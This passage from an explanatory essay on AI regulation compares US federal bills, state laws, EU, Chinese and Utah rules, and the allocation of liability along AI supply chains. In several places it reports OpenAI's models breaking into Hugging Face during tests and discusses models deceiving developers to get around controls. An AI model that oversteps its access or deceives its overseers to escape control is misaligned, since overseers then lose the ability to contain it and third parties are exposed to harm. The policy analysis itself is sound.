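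Developers would have chosen their own IVO, giving it a reason to be lenient. To offset this, the bill would have revoked an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix that the developer failed to make. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, an IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

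The Secretary could then have suspended the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order would have lasted 45 days and a final order 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could have challenged either order at an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have had to justify it. Fines would have been up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order and up to $1 million per day for most other violations. At the lower rate, a single violation that continued for a year could have cost $365 million, compared with $1 million in California.

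### The newer federal bills

Trahan issued a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November 2026, but Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December. Also on 19 November, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and a draft of the text followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, then introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills, none of which is law.

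| Proposal | Trigger | Testing | Power to block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, original | Model above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for richer developers | Annual audits for large developers, and ongoing assessment by a licensed IVO for very large ones | Temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risk | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports |
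| FRONTIER Act, revised | Advanced models | Independent verification organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company | Government evaluators inside the companies, applying government standards | Commerce Secretary can block release, and can issue emergency orders | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

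The MONITOR Act would go furthest in requiring permission, by creating a licensing system that Hashim and colleagues describe as formalising what the Trump administration already does. A developer would need approval before releasing a model, whereas the original FRONTIER Act would have allowed release unless an official found a reason to stop it. This difference could determine whether a model is released when evidence is thin, as it often is with new models.

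Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models, so developers couldn't choose a lenient evaluator. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A test before release could not enforce such a ban, because a company might build a model's successor using a model it never releases.

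The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after enactment. The original FRONTIER Act allowed a year for frameworks and audits. In 2026 models went from completing AISI's easier test network to completing Zero Energy in about eight months. A regulator that began work 18 months from now would probably face models quite different from those the draft was written for. Most of that delay may be unavoidable, since the government would have to write standards and hire people able to apply them.

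Other proposals are at an earlier stage. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day in October, a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks. The month before, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and that the president still opposed regulation. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

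### Duties that reach beyond the model

The compute threshold, the capability tests and the duty to protect the weights concern the model itself, but several other duties depend on what happens to the model after training.

Under the original FRONTIER Act, a developer would have had to publish a new report after a "substantial modification". This term covered significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding a feature, if the change made a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A developer that gave its chatbot a powerful new tool could therefore have had to publish a report even if the model's parameters had not changed. The duty would not have applied to an integrator that added the same tool.

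The bill was less clear about fine-tuning by other firms. It counted the computing for the original training run together with any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Under a literal reading, a small firm that downloaded a model already above 10²⁶ operations and trained it a little more might have become a frontier developer, which can hardly have been the aim. The EU's suggested threshold for fine-tuning, one-third of the original computing, is meant to avoid such results.

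Some of these laws and bills also cover a developer's internal use of its models. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on another schedule. The SAFE draft would require government tests before internal use as well as before release. These duties leave gaps, but they go further than rules that apply only once a product reaches customers.

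Incident reporting extends furthest along the supply chain, though how far depends on the definition of an incident. Suppose the woman in the triage example had died, and the assistant ran on a model with systemic risk. If the model had contributed to her death, even indirectly, the EU's code would require its developer to report the death within ten days of learning about it. The same death would not count as an incident in California, because it is far short of 50 deaths and involves no weapon, crime or escape from control. Even in the EU, the developer might never learn of the death, because the hospital has the records.

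California's definition also misses some events much closer to what its drafters feared. Loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that a federal draft from June 2026 dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out deception. The FRONTIER Act restored deception and still required no injury for a loss of control. The break-in would probably have qualified under that bill, though its definitions did not explain what "loss of control" means. Near misses are the most useful incidents for a regulator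 to hear about, so covering them seems a clear improvement on the state laws.

Liability works differently because it attaches to the harm rather than the model's abilities. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer could be liable even after passing every government test. This suits a case like Hugging Face, where the developer was running the models. It fits less well if an integrator gave a model careless instructions and too many permissions. The developer did not intend the result, but the integrator may have been the one who could have prevented it.

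### Whether federal law should override the states

A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so 50 different sets of safety rules for it would add a lot of paperwork and perhaps little safety. This is the best argument for letting federal law override, or "preempt", state law on frontier models. It is stronger for models than for deployed systems, since a hospital already works under its own state's rules. But California, New York and Illinois have mostly copied one another, which makes the argument less persuasive.

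The Trump administration wanted to override state AI laws well before Congress had a serious federal law to replace them. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The following June, Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages. It would impose federal duties on frontier developers and override state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the override could apply to all three state frontier laws.

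In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States would have kept general laws, protections for children, rules on what their own agencies buy, and rules for people and organisations that deploy or use AI. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, presented this as an answer to the earlier criticism. In effect, the federal government would have regulated frontier models and left deployment largely to the states.

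The bill's effect on the three existing laws was less clear. The ban covered "new" duties, but Trahan's summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as examples of its targets, and governors had already signed all three. If the bill had displaced SB 53 on enactment, California's developers could have spent a year under neither set of rules before the federal framework duties began.

By December the position had reversed. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Rep. Sara Jacobs described SAFE as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, its only Republican sponsor, stressed that it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.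 A floor is less simple than a single national rule, but a state like Illinois could try compulsory audits before anyone had to decide whether the whole country needed them.

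## The case for regulating deployed systems and their uses

The frontier laws apply to a model because of its abilities or the computing power used to train it, regardless of who uses it. Critics think regulation should not start there, because nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who will use it, what it can access or change, and who checks its output. In the triage example, the hospital changed the risk to its patients by switching off the low-confidence warnings, even though the model stayed the same.

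Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay for their newsletter. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer would therefore have to stop its model from writing emails altogether to keep it from writing phishing emails.

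They think the same is true of biological weapons. Much of the information is already online, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing the organism and spreading it. Most of a would-be attacker's questions would be about general biology, so a model that was certain not to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, considers giving the model more context, such as the user's personal data, to help it judge intent. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it breaks a basic rule of computer security, that software should have access only to what it needs.

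Some proponents of regulating deployed systems would put most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners catch phishing whether a person or a machine wrote it, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders. The 2024 essay would also require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, since misuse is easier to recognise across hundreds of requests from an account than in a single request.

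Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so developers should train models to refuse to make them. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. This seems right, and the Zero Energy test shows why. AISI told the models to take control of a network, so they knew what the task was. But a security firm hired to test a company's defences might give the same instruction, so a model would still lack the context to tell a crime from legitimate work. A wrong guess could do far more harm here, though, than with a marketing email.

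### Sector regulators and ordinary harms

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that high-risk sectors already have regulators, whose rules apply whether or not a company uses AI. In their 2025 essay, they use self-driving cars as an example. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, which they think is a big part of why it fell behind. Regulators could act because a crash is easy to see and to trace to a product. Social media is their counterexample. Researchers still dispute how much harm its recommendation algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow.

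Critics have several objections to rules that limit who can build or release powerful models. Such rules could leave the market with a few suppliers, so that one flaw would affect every product built on the same model. Only those suppliers' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs. The rules would also do little about discrimination, job losses or surveillance, which can result from the use of ordinary models and which Narayanan and Kapoor consider more important than catastrophic scenarios.

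In May 2026 they returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts on anticipated harms, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that restricting model releases would gain at most a few months, because other developers catch up. They prefer building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, this includes using AI to find weaknesses in the networks of schools, hospitals and power grids. They support transparency and audits for AI companies, and think that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare.

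The later Astra results make this position harder to hold. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. If someone released an open-weight model as capable as Astra, it would be hard to call the added risk small. They could fairly reply that Zero Energy had out-of-date software and no security team, problems that resilience would address. But they also admit in their May essay that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs. A few extra months might then matter a good deal to a hospital that has not yet updated its machines.

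A single model, impressive or disappointing, doesn't settle the larger dispute, because one product provides little evidence of how a technology will spread. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange, in a 2025 guide to their views, that disappointment with GPT-5 had won them new readers.

### More rules for uses, or fewer rules for models

People who want governments to regulate uses rather than models do not all want the same laws. Some want strong duties for employers, landlords and hospitals that use AI. Others mainly want to stop new rules for developers, and would add little or nothing for anyone else.

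The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, is in the first camp, and The Advocates, a libertarian group, is in the second. The Advocates' *Freedom First* argues that laws on fraud, consumer protection and civil rights already cover harms from AI, and that officials should enforce them before seeking new powers. The free-speech group FIRE compares AI with the printing press and wants the law to protect the tools that produce knowledge as it protects the knowledge itself.

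Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for building models, but they call the choice between regulation and the spread of AI a false one. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, says their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes or the displacement of workers. Their opposition to licences therefore does not imply that they would oppose a rule on automated hiring.

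### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed the first broad US state law of this kind in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems that played a substantial part in consequential decisions about jobs, education, housing, health care, insurance, and financial, legal or government services. Developers would have had to document a system's limits and training data, and deployers would have had to assess its effects, tell people when they used it and explain unfavourable decisions. Both would have had to try to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats protected groups.

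Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms. Legislators moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued, arguing that the act violated its right to free speech. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

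Colorado's replacement law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. If a screening tool leads a landlord covered by the law to reject a tenant, he must tell her that he used it and explain the rejection, within 30 days according to Bright Defense's *Colorado Rewrites Major AI Law Ahead of January 2027 Rollout* (2026). She can correct false information about herself and, in some cases, have a person reconsider the decision. The state attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation.

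EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that many of the organisations likely to use such tools are exempt, and that people cannot themselves sue over violations. The loss of the duty on discrimination may matter more. The tenant can see a mistake in her own record, but not whether the tool rejects applicants like her more often than others. Civil rights law still forbids such discrimination, but someone has to discover it before the law can be enforced. The 2024 act would have made the landlord or the tool's developer look for it.

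### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is a product that already needs an outside safety check, such as a lift or a medical device, or is a safety component of one. The second is when its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring, border control and emergency triage. An Annex III system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task, but an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

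Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, check the quality of its data, and design it so that it keeps logs and a person can oversee it. The provider must also test the system's accuracy and security, write instructions for deployers, and register most Annex III systems in an EU database. A deployer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone competent, and watch for problems. Public bodies and some private firms must also assess the effect on people's rights before they start using a system. The Act adds some duties for suppliers of components.

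For the triage assistant, this would require the integrator to explain what the low-confidence warnings were for, and would forbid the hospital from switching them off against the instructions. Testing the model alone would not have caught the hospital's decision to switch them off.

The rules require less outside approval than readers might expect from the term "high-risk". Providers of most Annex III systems check their own compliance, while many regulated products, including higher-risk medical devices, need an independent assessment. National authorities can investigate afterwards, and large companies face the same maximum fine for most breaches as providers of general-purpose models.

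The EU has postponed these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The resulting law set the 2 December 2027 start date for Annex III systems and moved the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by its start date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems have a separate deadline. The Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025.

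### China's filing of public services

China's main rule on generative AI, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, took effect on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not research or tools that a company uses only internally. A hospital could run a triage assistant for its nurses without filing it under these measures, but a chatbot that advised patients at home would be covered.

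A service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category officials interpret broadly, must pass a security assessment and file with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A 2024 technical document requires providers to test that the service refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample it should. The risks it covers include discrimination, privacy violations and political content that the state forbids. A company that builds an app on a model someone else has already filed can usually complete a shorter local registration. AlienChat's makers used a foreign model and completed neither the full process nor the local registration.

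China's requirements combine both approaches. Public deployment triggers the assessment, but much of the assessment concerns the model's answers and training data. The requirements also show that a state can require approval before a service launches without setting a capability threshold. Governments that do not share China's aims on political speech could copy the procedure without the list of forbidden subjects, though they would have to agree on their own list.

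### Utah's acne prescriptions

A regulator can also approve one deployment and set its limits in detail. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can make agreements that change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. In October 2026 it began a pilot under such an agreement with Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatments (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

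The app serves adults in Utah and can prescribe only topical treatments, which patients put on their skin. It offers no oral medicines and does not treat severe acne. It uses photographs of the face and structured clinical data to choose from treatment plans approved in advance, and it cannot devise a new one. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how the physicians' role changes as more patients use it:

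| Stage | Patients | Physician's check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Reviews prescriptions daily, after the app has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Reviews a sample each week |

The pilot ends on 5 October 2027. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), limits the legal relief to the services in Nolla's proposal. If Nolla wanted to treat eczema as well, all the parties would have to sign a written amendment. The company may not sell patients' data, use its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the app's output, or advertise the agreement as the state's endorsement.

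The short drug list probably does more for safety than any test of the underlying model would, because even a more capable model in the same app couldn't prescribe an opioid. Nolla may need an amendment to change the model, depending on how precisely its proposal describes the technology. A new version might make different mistakes when prescribing the same drugs.

The patient numbers are small for finding rare errors. If physicians find no dangerous prescription among the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level and with one prescription per patient. After 600 patients without one, the limit would fall to about 0.5%. These limits seem tolerable for acne creams but not for blood thinners. They also hold only if the reviewers notice every dangerous prescription. One of the physicians overseeing the pilot is Nolla's own chief medical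 adviser, so it matters that Utah has brought in outside evaluators for its new clinical pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in earlier real cases. An older Utah pilot gives some idea of how such figures hold up under supervision. In that pilot, Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says physicians will check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and physicians agreed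 with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the true agreement rate could be higher or lower. The pilot was still in its first phase after those five months, which suggests that its limits are slowing the rollout as intended.

Utah can waive only its own laws. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot raises questions under federal law. The app may count as a medical device that needs review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it is unclear whether an AI tool may issue a first prescription at all.

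### The burden on developers

Rules for uses can burden developers as much as rules for models. Colorado's 2024 act required paperwork from both developers and deployers, and Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports fears that technology companies would avoid the state because of it. The act could also have affected far more firms than California's SB 53, whose main duties fall on a few rich laboratories. Some of the firms affected by Colorado's act would have been small, although deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees could avoid several duties if they met certain conditions.

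Narayanan and Kapoor share part of this worry. They think lists of high-risk sectors can be a mistake because tasks within a sector differ so much. A benefits office might use AI to decide who gets money, or only to turn scanned forms into text. They also warn against making a model's developer responsible for risks in particular deployments, since the developer cannot know what every customer will do.

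Better drafting can address much of this. A law can cover decisions rather than whole sectors, as the EU tries to do with its exemption for narrow tasks, and assign each duty to the organisation that makes the relevant choice. In Utah, the agreement places the duties on the company that set up the app and none on whoever trained the underlying model. A small firm's costs also seem less unusual when compared with what it already spends on complying with medical or employment law.

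Even with these answers, regulating uses is politically difficult. A legislature that wants to protect people from bad automated decisions has to impose duties on the many organisations that make them, and those organisations will object. Rules for a few developers have proved easier to bring into force. In December 2026 the EU can fine a company over a model with systemic risk but not yet over a badly designed triage assistant, and Colorado repealed its duties before anyone had to comply.

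### Trade-offs across a general technology

In *AI Is Not A Product*, AI policy writer Anton Leicht objects to regulating AI product by product. Leicht points out that the same abilities that make a model a good tutor for children can make it useful to criminals. A regulator can't remove the harm and keep the benefit, so it has to weigh them against each other, which Leicht thinks product rules do badly. Groups worried about scams, pathogens or jobs each ask for restrictions in their own area, and nobody speaks for the benefits spread across all the others. Liability law has a similar problem, because a company can't defend itself against one injured person by showing how many others it helped. Leicht considers the EU AI Act an example of the result, since one system can face general, risk-based and sector rules at once.

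Product regulators do weigh benefits against harms, however. The FDA approves drugs with serious side effects when the benefits for the intended patients are large enough, and Utah accepted some risk of bad acne prescriptions to make treatment easier to get. But a medical regulator cannot decide whether a model's value to doctors justifies the harm hackers could do with it. Leicht's objection is therefore strong for decisions about releasing a general-purpose model, but much weaker for those about using it in a clinic.

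Leicht also argues that agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, will break the link between a user's intentions and the outcome. Someone may give an agent vague instructions, or several people may share the same agent. A deployer can still limit what an agent may open, spend or change, as Nolla's app limits what it can prescribe. Such limits work less well for a general assistant, which people buy because they do not want to list its tasks in advance.

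Some harms build up across many products. Leicht's example is the argument that smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health. If that is true, no review of a single phone or app would have prevented it. Leicht would instead direct policy at the inputs to AI, such as computing and the companies that build models, and he accepts that this means tolerating "some preventable near-future harms". But it is not obvious that this approach would have protected teenagers either, because an official who inspected a phone maker in 2007 would have had no more idea of what teenagers would be doing in 2015 than one who inspected the phone.

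Models used inside the company that made them are a harder problem. Korzekwa (2023) complained in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals ignored the realities of creating powerful AI safely. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, when there was no product for a regulator to approve. A law on uses could cover such tests by treating the developer as the deployer of its own model and limiting what the model may connect to. Colorado's law does not do this because it covers decisions about consumers, and the EU's list of high-risk uses has no entry for a laboratory's security tests.

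## Dividing duties along the supply chain

Some researchers conclude that the law should give each firm duties that match what it knows and what it can change, rather than target only the model or only its final use. A law that binds only developers can't stop a hospital from turning off a system's warnings. If the law binds only hospitals, the developer doesn't have to share its test results with them.

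*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for industries that already have regulators, such as banking. Regulators normally hold a bank responsible because they assume its staff can foresee and control what it does. But if the bank uses an AI agent that several other firms helped to build, some of the risks come from those firms' choices. The suppliers may keep what they know confidential or not realise they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when the parts start working together. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but extend some duties to its suppliers. They also point out that the present rules can reward ignorance, because a firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence against itself.

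### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a firm cannot see the rest of its supply chain. A firm generally knows the organisations it deals with directly, and perhaps the ones those organisations deal with. The hospital in the triage example knows the integrator and may know whose model the assistant uses. It probably doesn't know which company hosts the model, whether that company runs a compressed version, or who labelled the training data. Similarly, the developer probably doesn't know all the organisations that use its model further down the chain.

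Even direct partners hide information from each other. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of system prompts, notes that every organisation in a chain can add its own instructions to a model but can see only the ones it wrote, and treats this as a cause of unintended bias. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), reliance on a proprietary service can stop anyone from tracing a fault beyond a single company.

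Supply chains can also change from one request to the next. Software that detects a face in a video might send the image to a second company's service to identify the person, and that service might alert a third company. If no face appears, the second and third companies are not involved.

Cobbe and colleagues therefore doubt that laws built around risk management, such as the EU AI Act, suit these supply chains. Assessing a risk takes knowledge of how a system was made and where people will use it, and often no firm has enough of both. Their conclusion seems too strong, because a hospital could learn a lot by running the assistant on the records of past patients whose outcomes it knows. The horizon is a better argument against relying on one firm's assessment than against risk management laws.

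Firms also differ in power. A small software company may depend entirely on one cloud provider, while that provider has many other customers and can offer standard terms that disclaim responsibility. Cobbe and colleagues want regulators to focus particularly on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose services appear in so many supply chains. The researchers offer no detailed plan for extending the horizon and do not think it will be easy.

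### A map of the AI supply chain

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to trace AI supply chains using public documents. They started with 36 large model providers, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral AI. For each provider and each month from November 2022 to October 2026, their software searched Google for terms such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing". It downloaded the pages it could open, and a language model read each one twice and recorded who supplied, funded, owned or regulated whom.

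The result covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations. For most of their analysis, Cen and colleagues dropped organisations that rarely appeared, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. They checked 50 random records by hand. Forty-five were fully correct, one listed a completed deal as a proposal, and they could not verify the other four. The recorded links therefore seem fairly reliable, and missing links are the bigger problem.

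The map is very uneven. Among companies, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the links. Cen and colleagues also use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of the firms' shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Each s is one company's share of the recorded relationships. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For chips and computing, the index is 0.054, equivalent to about 18 equal-sized firms, although that part of the map includes 740 companies. For models, the equivalent is about 28 firms out of 1,204. Cen and colleagues think shares of revenue would show even more concentration.

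They also report that concentration is rising, but this trend is less clear than the overall level. The top tenth's share has grown since late 2023, but so has the number of equal-sized firms implied by the index, which suggests that concentration is falling.

To find chokepoints, the researchers grouped organisations that share many partners and counted each organisation's partners outside its own group. In chips and computing, NVIDIA had 165 and AMD came second with 48. A failure at NVIDIA, or a rule binding it, would affect many otherwise separate parts of the industry. But a count of partners can miss a supplier whose few customers have no alternative. The Dutch company ASML isn't in the top ten on this measure, though the makers of the most advanced chips depend on its machines.

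Public documents leave out private deals, and the searches favoured English-language pages that were free to read. About 80% of the links in the map appear in only one document. The choice of starting points matters more, because a search that begins with 36 model providers will tend to put them near the centre. Some of the concentration therefore comes from the method, as Cen and colleagues partly acknowledge. Coverage is thinner further down the chain, where a small triage-software firm and its hospital customers may never announce their contract.

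The map can still show relationships that the firms' own customers might miss. In one record, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence, so ByteDance is two steps from the developer. A regulator could use such records to decide which large suppliers to question first. To trace a particular accident, it would need the power to demand private contracts and logs.

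### Bias from several suppliers

*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes how this problem affects hiring. One supplier's parser turns CVs into structured data, another supplier's software ranks the applicants, and the employer sets the score they need for an interview. Each part can look fair on its own while the whole process discriminates.

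Their study reviews research and laws and does not measure a real hiring system, so some invented numbers may help. Under a common US rule of thumb, a selection process needs justification if one group's success rate is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. Suppose 1,000 equally qualified people from each of two groups apply for jobs:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's rate compared with A's |
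|---|---|---|---|
| Parser reads the CV correctly | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 90% |
| Ranking software shortlists the applicant | 500 of 1,000 | 405 of 900 | 90% |
| Applicant's score meets the employer's cut-off | 200 of 500 | 146 of 405 | 90% |
| Whole process | 200 of 1,000 | 146 of 1,000 | 73% |

Every stage passes the four-fifths test, but the whole process fails because the ratios multiply (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73). If any one of the three firms closed its gap, the overall ratio would rise to 0.81 and pass, so each firm could truthfully say that either of the others might have solved the problem.

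Real cases can be more complicated. One supplier may pursue fairness by ignoring applicants' sex while another tries to equalise selection rates, and the combined system may meet neither aim. The suppliers also update their software at different times.

The employer could compare final results without seeing inside any of the tools, but only if it knew the applicants' sex or ethnicity. Job platforms often hold the data needed for this comparison and have no duty to share it. Even with a clear result, the employer would not know which part to fix. It also could not retrain a supplier's software, and the supplier could not change the employer's cut-off.

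New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, puts all the duties on employers. They must commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary, but suppliers can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Research cited by Sharma and Molamohammadi found that only 5% of employers had posted the required reports, though some of the others may not have used tools the law covers.

Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend that auditors test the parts separately and together. They also want employers and suppliers to log the software versions and settings behind each decision. In the example, an auditor with access to the parts and logs could replace one stage at a time and see how the result changed. But they call for audits at least quarterly, which would be a lot to ask of a small employer.

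### When a customer becomes a provider

Article 25 of the EU AI Act moves a provider's duties to a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party in some cases. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this happens if that party puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A hospital that used a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to see first could therefore become the provider of a high-risk system. If a firm only rebrands a system, a contract can allocate the duties differently, according to the text on activeMind.legal's *Article 25* page.

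Cobbe and colleagues objected that an early draft of this rule would have held a customer responsible for training and testing it had no way to inspect, but not the company that did the work. They feared that customers would just pretend to comply. The final Act partly addresses this by requiring the original provider to cooperate with the new provider and supply necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* explains.

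The original provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company that did so would not have to help the hospital under this rule. That seems fair if the hospital ignored a plain warning, but the exemption also gives every chatbot company a reason to include one.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will give. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The agreement covers only a provider's direct suppliers, so it does little to extend the accountability horizon. The dates in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) confirm that the delay for high-risk systems applies to all of Article 25.

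A separate rule covers firms that modify general-purpose models. The Act itself doesn't settle who is responsible for the result, according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). For the 300-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, the Commission's suggested threshold of one-third of the original compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose the triage integrator fine-tunes that model once on two million notes of 500 tokens each:

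6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

This is less than one six-thousandth of the threshold. Very few integrators will cross it, which spares small firms the paperwork. But a firm that removed a model's safeguards by fine-tuning and offered the result as a general chatbot would also stay below the threshold, and Article 25 would not apply unless the chatbot had a high-risk use.

### Product liability

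The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies after someone is harmed. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software as a product, even when customers only use it over the internet. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

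The directive applies to the manufacturer, the maker of a defective component, the importer, and any firm that substantially modifies the product outside the original maker's control. If several firms are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The patient in the triage example could sue the integrator, and also the developer if the defect lay in the model. The nurse's part in the mistake would not reduce what the companies owed the patient. A court could order the companies to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if they refused.

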